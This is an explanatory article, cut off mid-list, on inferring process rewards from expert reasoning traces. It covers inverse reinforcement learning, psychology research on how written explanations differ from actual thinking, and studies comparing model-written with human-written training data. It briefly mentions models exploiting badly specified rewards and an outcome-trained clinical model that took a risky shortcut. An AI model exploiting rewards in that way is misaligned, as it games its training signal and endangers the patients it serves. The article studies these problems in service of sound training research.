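# Human Expert Reasoning as Evidence for Process Rewards in Language Models

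## What does it mean to infer a reward from an expert's written reasoning?

Many large language models now write out their reasoning before answering a question, and developers train the reasoning as well as the answer. One way to train it is to give it a reward, which is a number for how good the reasoning is. For school arithmetic, a short program can produce that number by comparing the model's answer with the known one. There is usually no such program for a clinical assessment or a legal opinion, but experts in those fields have written down a good deal of their reasoning. One line of research tries to work backwards from that writing to a reward.

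### How a model writes, and how developers train it

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far; the software draws one and adds it to the end. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, illustrate this with the fragment "The color of the sky". The model picks "is", the fragment grows by one word, and the model picks "blue". They treat this as a chain of decisions in which the text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and the effect of the action is known in advance, since the token simply joins the text. The probability of a whole text $y$ of $T$ tokens, given a question $x$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

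$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the policy $\pi$ here is the language model being trained. A *reasoning trace* is the written steps that lead from a question to an answer, whether a person or a model wrote them. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, count the line that states the answer as the last step of the trace.

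The most direct use of an expert's trace is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the developer adjusts the model to make each token of the trace more probable, given the question and the expert's preceding tokens. Training minimizes the sum of $-\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ over the trace. A token with a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to that sum, and a token with a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6. Training therefore pushes hardest on the tokens that were most improbable under the model, regardless of whether they carry the decisive idea or only reflect the expert's habit of writing "whence".

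Reinforcement learning needs no target text. In the version now common for reasoning, the model writes several traces for the same question, and a reward function scores each one. Training then makes the traces that scored above the group's average more probable and the rest less probable. The model learns only from its own traces, which limits what it can learn. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, point out that a problem yields no signal when every sampled answer is wrong, because all the rewards are zero. The model then learns nothing from the hardest problems, so expert solutions are of interest even in mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

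### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer and is typically 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A *process reward* attaches a score $r_t$ to each step of the trace and adds the scores up. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the tradeoff between them. Outcome rewards are easy to obtain wherever there is a *verifier*, a program or procedure that automatically checks whether an answer is right, but they don't indicate which step caused the success or failure. Process rewards do, but they are harder to collect, and a model can more easily exploit them if they are badly specified.

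Whether the difference matters depends on how often a right answer comes from faulty reasoning. Uesato and colleagues measured this on grade-school word problems. They compared a model trained only on whether its final answers were right with a model fine-tuned on human-written solutions, taking each model's majority answer over 96 samples. The two had similar final-answer error rates, at 23.5% and 22.3%. Among traces that reached a correct answer, human annotators found at least one bad step in 19.8% of those from the outcome-trained model and 11.4% of those from the fine-tuned one. The size of this gap is uncertain because the annotators disagreed a good deal and the ranges for the two figures overlap, but there was also a gap when a learned reward model chose among the samples (12.4% against 4.4%).

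Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023) trained some reward models on labels for each step of a solution and others on a single label for the whole solution. They then used each model to pick the best of 500 solutions to a problem. The models trained on step labels picked better with every amount of training data tested. The researchers attribute part of the advantage over plain answer-checking to solutions that reach the correct answer by incorrect reasoning, which answer-checking marks as successes.

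A process reward, whatever its source, scores only written steps, and these can be useful to a model without being valid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports an experiment with grade-school problems whose traces a program can check. Models trained on traces with a tenth of the tokens in the prefix sentences shuffled kept nearly all their accuracy, but none of the traces they generated passed the check. The paper cautions that an invalid trace does not prove that no useful reasoning went on inside the model.

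### Fields without a verifier

In medicine, a program can check some answers but not others. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers score answers to closed-ended medical questions directly and use another language model as a judge where answers are hard to verify. The judge's scores are opinions, subject to whatever biases that model has.

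A checkable answer is also not always enough. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, built simulated patients for whom the best action is known exactly. The model could request findings, with a penalty for each, and then had to commit to an action. In one high-risk case of abdominal pain, a model trained only on outcomes committed after one finding, whereas the optimal procedure gathers four before emergency treatment. They selected that case as an illustration, and their diagnostic test set held only two high-risk cases, so it is evidence that such shortcuts occur but weak evidence of how often. They add that communication, the expression of uncertainty and decisions shared with a patient may need human judgement, because no fixed program captures them.

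Some legal work can be verified automatically. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a system that translates legal text into a formal language and rewards the model when the resulting program passes a type check and a suite of tests, with partial credit for passing only the type check. This verifier covers formalised law, however, and judging whether a precedent is a fair analogy is a different kind of task. The training also starts from formalisations that experts wrote.

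*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) lists analytical writing, open-ended research and financial analysis among the tasks with no verifier. The criteria for these tasks are hard to specify, and acceptable answers vary widely. Some mathematics is similar, since an Olympiad proof has no final number to compare with a reference answer.

These fields can offer demonstrations instead. Cai and colleagues call them abundant, citing highly upvoted answers on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, but Mendes and colleagues say a high-quality expert solution to a hard problem may cost more than $1,000. The two descriptions are compatible because the web holds many finished answers but few full solutions to difficult problems by specialists. Inferring a process reward requires such full solutions, or at least writing that shows some of the reasoning.

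### Working backwards to a reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* reverses the usual order. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the inverse problem as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or its observed behaviour. Applied to written reasoning, the observed behaviour is a set of expert traces, and the task is to find a reward $R$ under which those traces score higher, on average, than the traces the policy now writes:

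$$\max_{R}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{expert}}\big[R(x,y)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

The first term is the average score of expert traces for a question, and the second is the average score of the policy's own traces. $R$ ranges over a limited family of scoring rules, usually those that a neural network of a given kind can express. In practice, researchers fit $R$ to widen the gap between the two terms, train the policy to earn more of $R$, which narrows the gap, and then refit $R$ against the improved policy. If $R$ is a sum of scores for single steps or tokens, the result is a process reward. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses an objective of this form in its method, R-AIRL, and assumes that the expert is approximately optimal under some hidden reward. In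 this literature, "expert" demonstrations can come from language models as well as people. Of the three datasets in the paper's main experiments, only the grade-school arithmetic had solutions written by people, and language models wrote the demonstrations for the other two.

Suppose a hospital pharmacist always checks kidney function before settling a dose, and the policy does so in two traces out of ten. A reward of one point for the check gives the pharmacist an average of 1.0 and the policy 0.2, a gap of 0.8. Suppose the pharmacist also always writes "renal fn" for "kidney function", and the policy never does. A reward of one point for the abbreviation gives a gap of 1.0, so by the formula alone it is a better reward than the one for checking kidney function.

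A large set of reward functions can make the same observed behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), an early formal treatment of inferring rewards from behaviour. Any method has to use something beyond the observed behaviour to choose among these reward functions.

### Why not simply copy?

Supervised fine-tuning on expert traces is already a form of learning from demonstrations, known in robotics as behaviour cloning, and is much simpler than inferring a reward. Its weakness is that the model is trained only to predict the next token after text an expert has written. In use, it continues its own text, including any errors, and may soon reach a position that no expert trace covers.

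Sun and van der Schaar restate a known bound on how a copier's mistakes accumulate. If the copier errs at a rate $\epsilon$ in the expert's own situations, the number of mistakes over $T$ steps can grow in proportion to $T^2\epsilon$. If it trains instead on the situations its own actions lead to, with the expert giving the right action in each, the growth is only in proportion to $T\epsilon$. For a trace of 1,000 tokens and an error rate of one in a thousand, that means about one mistake instead of about a thousand. The bound describes a worst case, and it counts every departure from the expert's choice as a mistake, which is too strict for prose, where several next words may do equally well. Even with these limits, there is reason to expect fewer mistakes when the copier trains on its own situations.

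Experts cannot review every trace a model samples, but a reward inferred from their reasoning can score any trace, including traces no expert would have written. The policy can therefore train on its own output. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) presents inferring an underlying reward, instead of copying the demonstrations, as an answer to the mismatch between the demonstrations and the policy's own behaviour. Fanconi and colleagues also use the score to rank finished traces and to look for the point where the reasoning first goes wrong, neither of which fine-tuning provides by itself.

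Sun and van der Schaar class both copying and inverse reinforcement learning as ways of matching the learner's behaviour to the expert's, so the contrast between them is easy to overstate. If a policy closed the gap with the expert under every reward in the family being considered, none of those rewards could be used to distinguish its traces from the expert's. Inverse reinforcement learning also produces a reward, whose usefulness depends on which features of the expert's reasoning it captures.

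### A text for a reader

A trace is *on-distribution* for a policy if the policy would write something like it with reasonable probability, and *off-distribution* if it rarely or never would. For a model that works line by line, "3 boxes of 12 make 36, and 36 − 5 = 31" is on-distribution and "clearly 31 remain" is off-distribution, though both are correct.

Expert traces tend to be off-distribution for the model being trained. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, found that human-written solutions have a higher loss at the start of fine-tuning than solutions sampled from a stronger language model, meaning that the model being trained assigns them lower probability. Mendes and colleagues give two reasons for this. Human solutions are didactic and skip steps that a reader can supply, as in "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain". They also lack the backtracking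 and self-correction common in the long traces of some current reasoning models.

An expert trace is a text that someone wrote for a reader, and it looks unlike anything the policy would produce. The formula above uses the difference between the expert's traces and the policy's. Some of that difference is better reasoning, but some is brevity, politeness to the reader, professional conventions, and the omission of false starts the expert may well have made. It is therefore unclear whether a process reward inferred from such texts would reward the reasoning the expert intended.

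## How does an expert's written solution differ from the thinking behind it?

A short contest problem shows most of the difference. It asks for the sum of all integer bases $b$ above 9 for which $17_b$ divides $97_b$. The subscript is the base in which to read the digits, so $17_b$ means $b+7$ and $97_b$ means $9b+7$. An expert might write the solution like this:

> We have $9b+7 = 9(b+7) - 56$, so $b+7$ must divide 56. Since $b > 9$, $b+7$ is 28 or 56. Hence $b$ is 21 or 49, and the sum is 70.

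The solution is correct and takes a minute to check. It would be surprising as a record of somebody's thinking, because nothing in the problem suggests starting with $9(b+7)$. The left column of the table below is an invented exploratory trace that shows how a person who began with small bases could have reached the answer.

| Constructed exploratory trace | What the polished solution keeps |
|---|---|
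| Try $b=10$. Does 17 go into 97? Five times is 85, remainder 12. No. | Nothing |
| $b=11$: 18 into 106, remainder 16. $b=12$: 19 into 115, remainder 1. Very close. | Nothing |
| $b=13, 14, 15$: remainders 4, 7, 10. The remainder grows by 3 and the divisor only by 1, so it will catch up. At $b=21$, 28 goes into 196 exactly 7 times. | The value 21, but not how it turned up |
| The quotient was 5, then 6, now 7. Does this go on forever? For large $b$ it gets close to 9, but it can't reach 9, because $9(b+7)$ is bigger than $9b+7$. | The factor 9, without the reason for choosing it |
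| Bigger by exactly 56, whatever $b$ is. So $b+7$ has to divide 56. | All of it, as the opening line |
| Divisors of 56: 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 14, 28, 56. But $b+7$ is at least 17. | The two divisors that survive |
| So $b$ is 21, which I had, or 49. Check 49: 56 into 448 is 8. Sum 70. | The answer, without the check |

The polished solution opens with an idea that took four steps to reach in the exploratory trace. It omits the failed trials, the reason for choosing 9, the six rejected divisors and the check on 49. A practised solver might have skipped the trials and subtracted a multiple of $b+7$ out of habit. That solver would have made the decisive choice without noticing it, and could hardly have written it down.

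### Explaining a judgement after making it

Someone who writes up a solution afterwards relies on a sense of how they reached it, and that sense is often wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people who explain a judgement usually work out what would plausibly lead someone to it and report that, rather than consulting a memory of how they reached it.

One of their main examples is an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and subjects had to tie them together. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds of this hint. Asked how they got the idea, they gave answers such as "It just dawned on me", and even under persistent questioning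 slightly less than a third mentioned the swinging cord. Some subjects had first seen a weight twirling on a cord, which Maier had found to be a useless hint. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the associated answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

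Such explanations can also be right. Nisbett and Bellows had women read a long job application in which the experimenters varied five facts, including the applicant's looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and then estimated how much each fact had influenced their ratings. Their estimates correlated 0.94 with the actual influences for ratings of her intelligence, but −0.31 for ratings of how likeable she was. Observers who saw only a summary of each fact did about as well as the readers on every rating (0.98 for intelligence). Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were drawing on common beliefs about what influences such judgements, and that those beliefs happen to be accurate for intelligence. Critics objected to the experiment's statistical tests, and a reanalysis found signs that the readers did have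 some access to their own thinking.

Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that a subject who named a different influence may often have been naming a real one. Their experiments used mainly students and shoppers, not experts working on hard problems. But they expected explanations to become more stereotyped over time, which is a concern for textbook solutions because the author may have solved the problem years earlier.

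### Thinking aloud

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) argues that the reliability of a verbal report depends on when and how a researcher asks for it. On this account, people can report only what they have paid attention to. That information stays briefly in short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items at once. Some of it passes into long-term memory, but people may later fail to retrieve it or may recall something similar instead. People who give a *concurrent* report, thinking aloud as they work, say things before they forget them. A *retrospective* report, given afterwards, depends on what they can still retrieve.

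Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head thinks of 315, the product of 7 and 45, and can report that step. But someone adding 3 and 4 just remembers 7 and has no intermediate step to report.

The instruction matters as well as the timing. In Ericsson and Simon's model, voicing thoughts already in words leaves the thinking much as it was, but explaining them changes it, because the speaker must attend to things the task itself didn't require. They describe an unpublished study in which psychologists made two rounds of clinical judgements. In the second, some had to talk while an experimenter pressed them for explanations. These psychologists took two to three times as long as those who worked in silence, and the weight they gave to different pieces of information seems to have shifted between rounds.

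Concurrent reports have generally been accurate on simple tasks. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, subjects stated the rule they were following before placing each card, and the placement matched what they had said on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. However, a card-sorting rule is much easier to state than the grounds for a diagnosis, so this result shows how accurate such reports can be under favourable conditions.

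Ericsson and Simon thought that most of Nisbett and Wilson's cases involved questions that subjects could not answer from memory. A subject asked why he accepted more electric shock than average can only speculate, because he never saw the other subjects and has no memory of the comparison. Ericsson and Simon also reread Maier's results. The subjects who forgot the hint, a swinging cord, were those who described the solution as arriving in a single step, while everyone who described more than one step mentioned it. This fits the idea that a thought that leads straight to an action may be forgotten before it can be reported. The subjects who credited the twirling weight are harder to explain this way, unless they were filling a gap in memory with a plausible guess, which is close to what Nisbett and Wilson say people do in general.

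The two accounts agree about written solutions, the kind of text that matters for process rewards. An expert usually writes a solution after solving the problem, and writes it to explain. For both reasons, it is a poor record of the expert's thinking, even when the expert is honest.

Concurrent reports would be a better record, but they used to be expensive because someone had to transcribe and code each recording by hand. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated both jobs with language-processing software. They recorded 640 people, a large sample for this kind of research, thinking aloud while playing the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. They then analysed how the reasoning varied from person to person. The puzzle suits the method because the player's attempts are short calculations that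 are easy to put into words. How well the automation would work for a lawyer or an engineer thinking aloud about a difficult case is an open question.

Researchers have collected verbal data from professionals at a smaller scale. *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation* (Militello, Salwei and colleagues) describes a study in which 102 anaesthesiologists worked through simulated emergencies and were interviewed about their thinking. Another project tried to have mathematicians write out their thinking specifically for training language models.

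### Steps that experts no longer notice

People who think aloud still leave out steps, and for experts this problem may be severe. Ericsson and Simon argue that, with practice, a process runs without its intermediate results passing through short-term memory. They compare this to a compiled computer program, which runs much faster but leaves fewer intermediate results to inspect. A novice may therefore be able to report a step that an expert cannot. They cite similar observations of chess grandmasters, who tended not to voice the information that led them directly to recognise a move.

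Research on surgical teaching has measured how much experts leave out when they describe a procedure. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons to describe how to insert an emergency shunt in the femoral artery. Four described it from memory, five had instruments and visual aids in front of them, and one, chosen at random, was interviewed using *cognitive task analysis*, a family of interview methods that prompt experts for the knowledge and decisions behind each part of a task. The surgeons working from memory left out nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. The interview produced a description about 70% more complete and accurate than the others, but because only one surgeon was interviewed, some of the advantage may have come from that surgeon rather than the method.

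*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) examines what experts leave out when they teach. Researchers videotaped three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They compared the lessons with a list of 46 steps drawn from structured interviews with three other surgeons.

| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Average number omitted | Share omitted |
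|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Action | 27 | 14 | 51% |
| Decision | 5 | 3.6 | 73% |

The experts mentioned about half of the actions but explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time. In structured interviews, the same experts described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% with prompts.

The samples are very small, and a list of five decisions can't support a precise percentage. The list also came from the same interview method that the researchers were evaluating. Some omissions may have been sensible, since a teacher need not mention what the trainees already know. Still, in both studies, experts who were trying to give instructions left out most of the decisions. Decisions are also what a process reward most needs to capture, because a trace that lists a surgeon's movements but not the signs that made her choose them would give a model little help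 with the next patient.

Prompting can also produce false reports. Ericsson and Simon point out that a person can answer "yes" when asked whether they used a particular subgoal without remembering that they did. Mentioning the subgoal unprompted is stronger evidence that they used it. Some of the steps that surgeons add under prompting may therefore be reconstructions of what a surgeon ought to consider. These steps still seem to help learners. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis in which instruction based on these interviews had a benefit of about 0.87 standard deviations, which is a large effect for teaching.

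The percentages may not fully apply to written reasoning. Surgery is partly manual, and Ericsson and Simon found that people give especially little detail when describing physical skills. A writer can also reread a draft and add missing steps. But a mathematician or lawyer has had just as many years to stop noticing routine steps.

### Writing for a reader

Even an expert who remembered everything would not write it all down. Hersh (1991), in *Mathematics has a front and a back*, borrowed a distinction from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who observed that a restaurant has a dining room for the public and a kitchen closed to them. The front of mathematics is the finished work in lectures, textbooks and articles. The back is where mathematicians try things, argue informally and get stuck. Hersh thought several common myths about mathematics are appealing because people who see only the front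 have little reason to doubt them. The biologist Peter Medawar had similarly complained that scientific papers read as though the conclusions had grown out of the data, when in practice the researchers had started with conjectures and set out to test them.

Greiffenhagen and Sharrock (2013) question whether the finished product is misleading. They compared the front and back regions directly, using graduate lectures in mathematical logic as the front and supervision meetings as the back. Their doubt is reasonable, because a proof would mislead only a reader who took it for a record of how it was found, and mathematicians don't read proofs that way. They know that someone tried other things first, and often they can guess what. Using a proof as a step-by-step demonstration of how to reason is closer to treating it as such a record.

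Writing for others also changes what goes on the page. Ericsson and Simon cite research by Werner and Kaplan in which people described things that have no ready name. What people wrote for their own later use was short and full of private references, while writing for somebody else took more work to find terms the other person would understand. Ericsson and Simon also cite a study by Silveira in which the number and kind of answers people gave on a creativity test changed when they had to write them instead of saying them. Silveira linked the difference to evaluation and censorship during writing. If that holds more widely, experts asked to write down their raw thoughts would filter them as they wrote.

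In the base-$b$ problem, an algebraist might find the 56 without writing $9(b+7)$. Setting $b = -7$ makes $b+7$ zero and $9b+7$ equal to −56, so by the remainder theorem, dividing $9b+7$ by $b+7$ leaves −56. She might still open the polished solution with the identity $9b+7 = 9(b+7) - 56$, because a reader can check it by multiplying out, without knowing the theorem. The solution would then begin with a step she never took, which complicates any attempt to infer a reward by assuming that she was only solving the problem.

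Experts cut different parts of their thinking for different readers. A referee wants the difficult step and would find the trial of $b=10$ a waste of space, while a beginner may need to see a small case before the algebra makes sense. An expert can therefore write two quite different solutions to a problem from the same thinking.

### When a justification is good enough

The polished solution can still be a good guide to the problem. A *justification* gives grounds for accepting a conclusion, while the *cause* of the conclusion is whatever led the expert to it. The two can differ without weakening the justification. For example, the argument that $b+7$ must divide 56 is valid whether the solver found it by trial, by a theorem or in some other way.

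In psychology, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber give a more general defence of reasons that people produce afterwards. They argue that people reason largely to justify themselves and persuade others, and that people are lazy and biased when they produce their own arguments but more exacting when they judge other people's. If they are right, an argument that expert readers have accepted has passed a test that the private thinking behind it never faced. A published solution could therefore be a better model for a process reward than a transcript of the expert's thoughts, which would include the prejudices and lucky guesses.

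Fiery Cushman defends rationalization, by which he means acting first and then constructing the beliefs and desires that would have made the act reasonable. People act partly on habit, instinct and social norms, which can contain useful information that nobody has put into words. Suppose a nurse always raises the head of the bed before feeding a patient because she was trained to, and later explains that it prevents choking. That wasn't why she did it, but the explanation is true, and she can use it to work out what to do when a bed won't tilt.

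Both arguments depend on the quality of the reasons. In the job-application experiment, people estimated accurately what had influenced them only when common beliefs about the subject were accurate. The same may hold in professional fields, where an expert's explanation will often follow the field's theory of good practice. In a mature field, that theory may be more trustworthy than any single expert's memory. But if the theory is mistaken or incomplete, many experts can make the same omission, and collecting more of their explanations won't correct it.

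A justification is also less useful to someone who hasn't found the answer yet. A model can use the polished solution to check that 70 is correct, but the next problem will need a different subtraction, or none. For that problem, it helps to know that a few small cases are worth trying and that a steadily growing remainder is a clue. A reward fitted only to polished solutions would have no examples of failed trials that were worth making.

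Outside mathematics, the written reasons may also be insufficient for the conclusion. Suppose a physician admits a patient because he looks grey and is sweating, but her note cites only a fast pulse and a slight fever. If she sent home ten other patients that week with the same pulse and fever, the reasons in the note don't explain her decision, and a model that learned to act on them would admit all eleven. Someone could discover this by comparing her notes with her decisions across the eleven patients, but not by reading only the one note, because the decision and the reasons in it both seem sensible.

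## Do models learn more from model-written reasoning than from human-written solutions?

Models usually get more final answers right after training on model-written solutions than on human-written ones. Researchers have tested this by fine-tuning copies of the same model on each kind of solution and comparing their scores on test questions. In some experiments, the copy trained on model-written solutions did better even though all of those solutions ended in wrong answers. The size of the advantage varies widely, and in some cases human-written solutions worked as well or better.

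Almost all of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, where models learn to copy human solutions rather than optimize a reward inferred from them. It is still relevant to process rewards, because a reward inferred from expert traces is meant to make the policy's reasoning more like those traces. If a policy gains little from resembling them, the reward has to capture something more specific than resemblance.

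A *model-written trace* is any trace sampled from a language model, often one stronger than the model being trained. A *self-generated trace* comes from the model that then trains on it.

### Training on a model's own correct solutions

*STaR* (2022) describes an early method for training a model on its own reasoning. The model attempts each problem step by step, then trains on the attempts that reach the right answer. In one variant, the model also sees the correct answer to problems it failed and writes reasoning that leads there. GPT-J, an open-source language model, scored 10.7% with this variant and 10.1% without it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A copy fine-tuned on the whole training set scored only 5.8%, although the other two had used less than 30% of it. But that copy had learned to give the final answer directly, with no reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show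 that the model's own reasoning was better training material than a human's.

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) compared training on model-written solutions with training on human-written ones. Its method, ReST-EM, had Google's PaLM 2 models write 32 solutions to each training problem in MATH, a collection of competition problems. It kept up to ten correct solutions per problem and fine-tuned the original model on them. The improved model then wrote the next batch. Test accuracy rose by 5.9 percentage points for a smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.3 for a larger one, and both did better than copies fine-tuned on the human solutions. On introductory programming problems, most of the gain came in the first round. A second round made the results worse, probably because the model was overfitting to a small set of problems.

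The researchers acknowledge that this comparison was not entirely fair, because a problem could have ten model-written solutions but typically only one human solution. They therefore ran a narrower test on about 5,000 problems, using either one human solution or one randomly chosen model-written solution for each. The model-written solutions still gave better results.

The narrower test is more convincing, but it has two weaknesses. In a related experiment, training on 4,000 problems gave slightly worse results than training on 2,000. Singh and colleagues took this as a sign of random variation between runs, which they lacked the resources to measure. The narrower test also left out every problem the model had failed to solve, where a human solution has the most to add.

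Singh and colleagues also cite a later study by Agarwal and colleagues in which model-written solutions worked better than human ones as examples in a prompt, without any training.

### Right and wrong answers from a stronger model

Chandra and colleagues included traces with wrong answers, which developers usually throw away. They had Gemma-2-27B write 64 solutions to each training problem and used a program to check the final answers. For each problem, they randomly picked one solution with a correct answer and one with a wrong answer where possible. They then fine-tuned smaller models separately on the human solutions, the correct-answer traces and the wrong-answer traces. On MATH, there were 7,500 human solutions and about 6,000 traces of each type. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-27B made so few mistakes that the researchers cut all three sets to 594 solutions each.

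The table gives each model's best test accuracy during training. The "untrained" column gives the model's accuracy before fine-tuning, with either zero or four worked examples in the prompt, whichever was better.

| Model and test | Untrained | Human solutions | Model-written, correct answer | Model-written, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 17% | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 19% | 19% | 22% | 23% |
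| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 53% | 56% | 52% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 25% | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39% | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 69% | 70% | 70% | 69% |

For Gemma and Llama, training on even the wrong-answer traces gave better results than training on the human solutions. After training on the human solutions, Llama did no better on either test than the untrained model did with four examples in its prompt.

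A trace with a wrong final answer can still contain mostly sound reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma-2-27B's traces with wrong answers and ten with correct answers. Six of the wrong-answer traces had only minor problems, while four of the correct-answer traces had faulty reasoning. One problem asks how many ways a student can choose four courses from six if the four must include English and at least one of the two mathematics courses. One trace counts the selections with both mathematics courses three times, omits those with only one, and reaches the correct total of 9 by luck. Another divides the cases properly but uses six instead of three as the number of ways to choose two subjects from three, and reaches 15. The second trace is a better example of how to count, but an answer check would discard it and keep the first.

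Correctness still matters when the traces come from the same source. In Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, the three models scored between 34% and 38% after training on traces with correct answers, but only between 16% and 21% after training on traces with wrong answers. There are no human solutions to Countdown, so this part of the study can't compare them with model-written traces.

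The researchers repeated the MATH experiment with Gemma-2-2B five times. Average accuracy was 16.2% with human solutions, 18.3% with wrong-answer traces and 22.3% with correct-answer traces. The standard deviations were all below one point, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences for this model.

The results for Llama on MATH are less reliable because they depend on reporting the best test accuracy in a run. That practice uses the test questions to decide when to stop training, which a developer could not do. When the researchers averaged the results instead, Llama scored 17% with human solutions, 18% with correct-answer traces and 15% with wrong-answer traces. On GSM8K, Llama still did better with model-written traces after averaging, scoring 48% or 49%, compared with 25% with human solutions.

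The training settings also affect the size of the gap. Across six combinations of learning rate and batch size, Gemma-2-2B scored two to six points higher on MATH when trained on correct model-written traces than when trained on human solutions. The main results use the combination that gave the six-point gap.

### Rewording human solutions

At the start of training on MATH, Gemma-2-2B had an average loss per token of 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.57 on the correct model-written ones. These losses correspond to typical token probabilities of about 42% and 57%. Chandra and colleagues suspected that the human solutions were harder to learn from because they were off-distribution. To test this, they had Gemma-2-27B reword the human solutions while keeping the logical steps and final answers.

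The rewording slightly lowered the *perplexity* of the solutions, from 3.996 to 3.873. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and it is lower for more predictable text. Accuracy on MATH rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B. Gemma-2-9B had reached only 34% with correct traces that Gemma-2-27B wrote from scratch, so the reworded human solutions were its best training set. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, rewording the human code raised accuracy by five or six points for Gemma-2-2B and Llama and by 18 for Qwen.

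These results suggest that the content of the human solutions was useful but something about their form made them harder to learn from. The evidence that low probability was the obstacle is weaker. The fall in perplexity is equivalent to a drop in loss of only about 0.03, while the starting losses on human and model-written solutions differed by 0.29. (The researchers presumably measured perplexity and loss differently, because a loss of 0.86 would mean a perplexity of about 2.4.) A drop of 0.03 seems too small to explain a gain of seven points.

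Formatting may explain part of the difference. In the researchers' printed example, the reworded solution ends with a set phrase that announces the final answer. The prompt asks for this phrase, but the human original lacks it. Training on the reworded solutions therefore gives the model practice in the expected format. The phrase may also lower the perplexity because the prompt spells it out.

In another experiment, Chandra and colleagues tested how much bad reasoning a model could tolerate in its training data. They prompted Gemma-2-27B to write completely flawed solutions with invented formulas. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the task is to find how many lemons make 4 gallons. The flawed solution multiplies by the square root of 24, divides by the cube root of 4 and gets 9.26 instead of 3. The researchers mixed flawed solutions like this with ones that reached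 correct answers, then trained Gemma-2-2B on the mixtures.

| Training set | Best MATH accuracy | Starting loss |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 17% | 0.86 |
| Model-written, no deliberately flawed traces | 23% | 0.57 |
| 25% flawed | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% flawed | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% flawed | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% flawed | 8% | 0.59 |

When a quarter of the traces were flawed, the model still did about as well as when it was trained on human solutions. When all of them were flawed, it scored below the 12% it had reached before training, when prompted without examples. Before training, the model predicted the flawed traces about as well as the correct ones, so a low starting loss doesn't show that a trace is worth learning from. The human solutions were much less predictable, but training on them gave better results than training on any mixture in which at least half the traces were flawed.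 The paper's subtitle, "When Distribution Matters More than Correctness in Reasoning Tasks", holds for moderate errors but not for thoroughly bad reasoning.

### Experts who tried to write out their thinking

The human solutions to MATH are polished write-ups. Experts might do better if they set out to show their thinking. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, tested this with volunteers who had been competitive problem solvers and were now students, professors and engineers. The volunteers solved 50 problems, mostly at the level of national high-school competitions and olympiads. Their solutions, a dataset called Nemotron-Math-HumanReasoning, went through four versions:

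- In version 1, the volunteers described their thought process in as much detail as they could, without imitating the style of reasoning models.
- Version 2 divided each solution into labelled phases, including a "But wait..." to mark a mistake or an obstacle.
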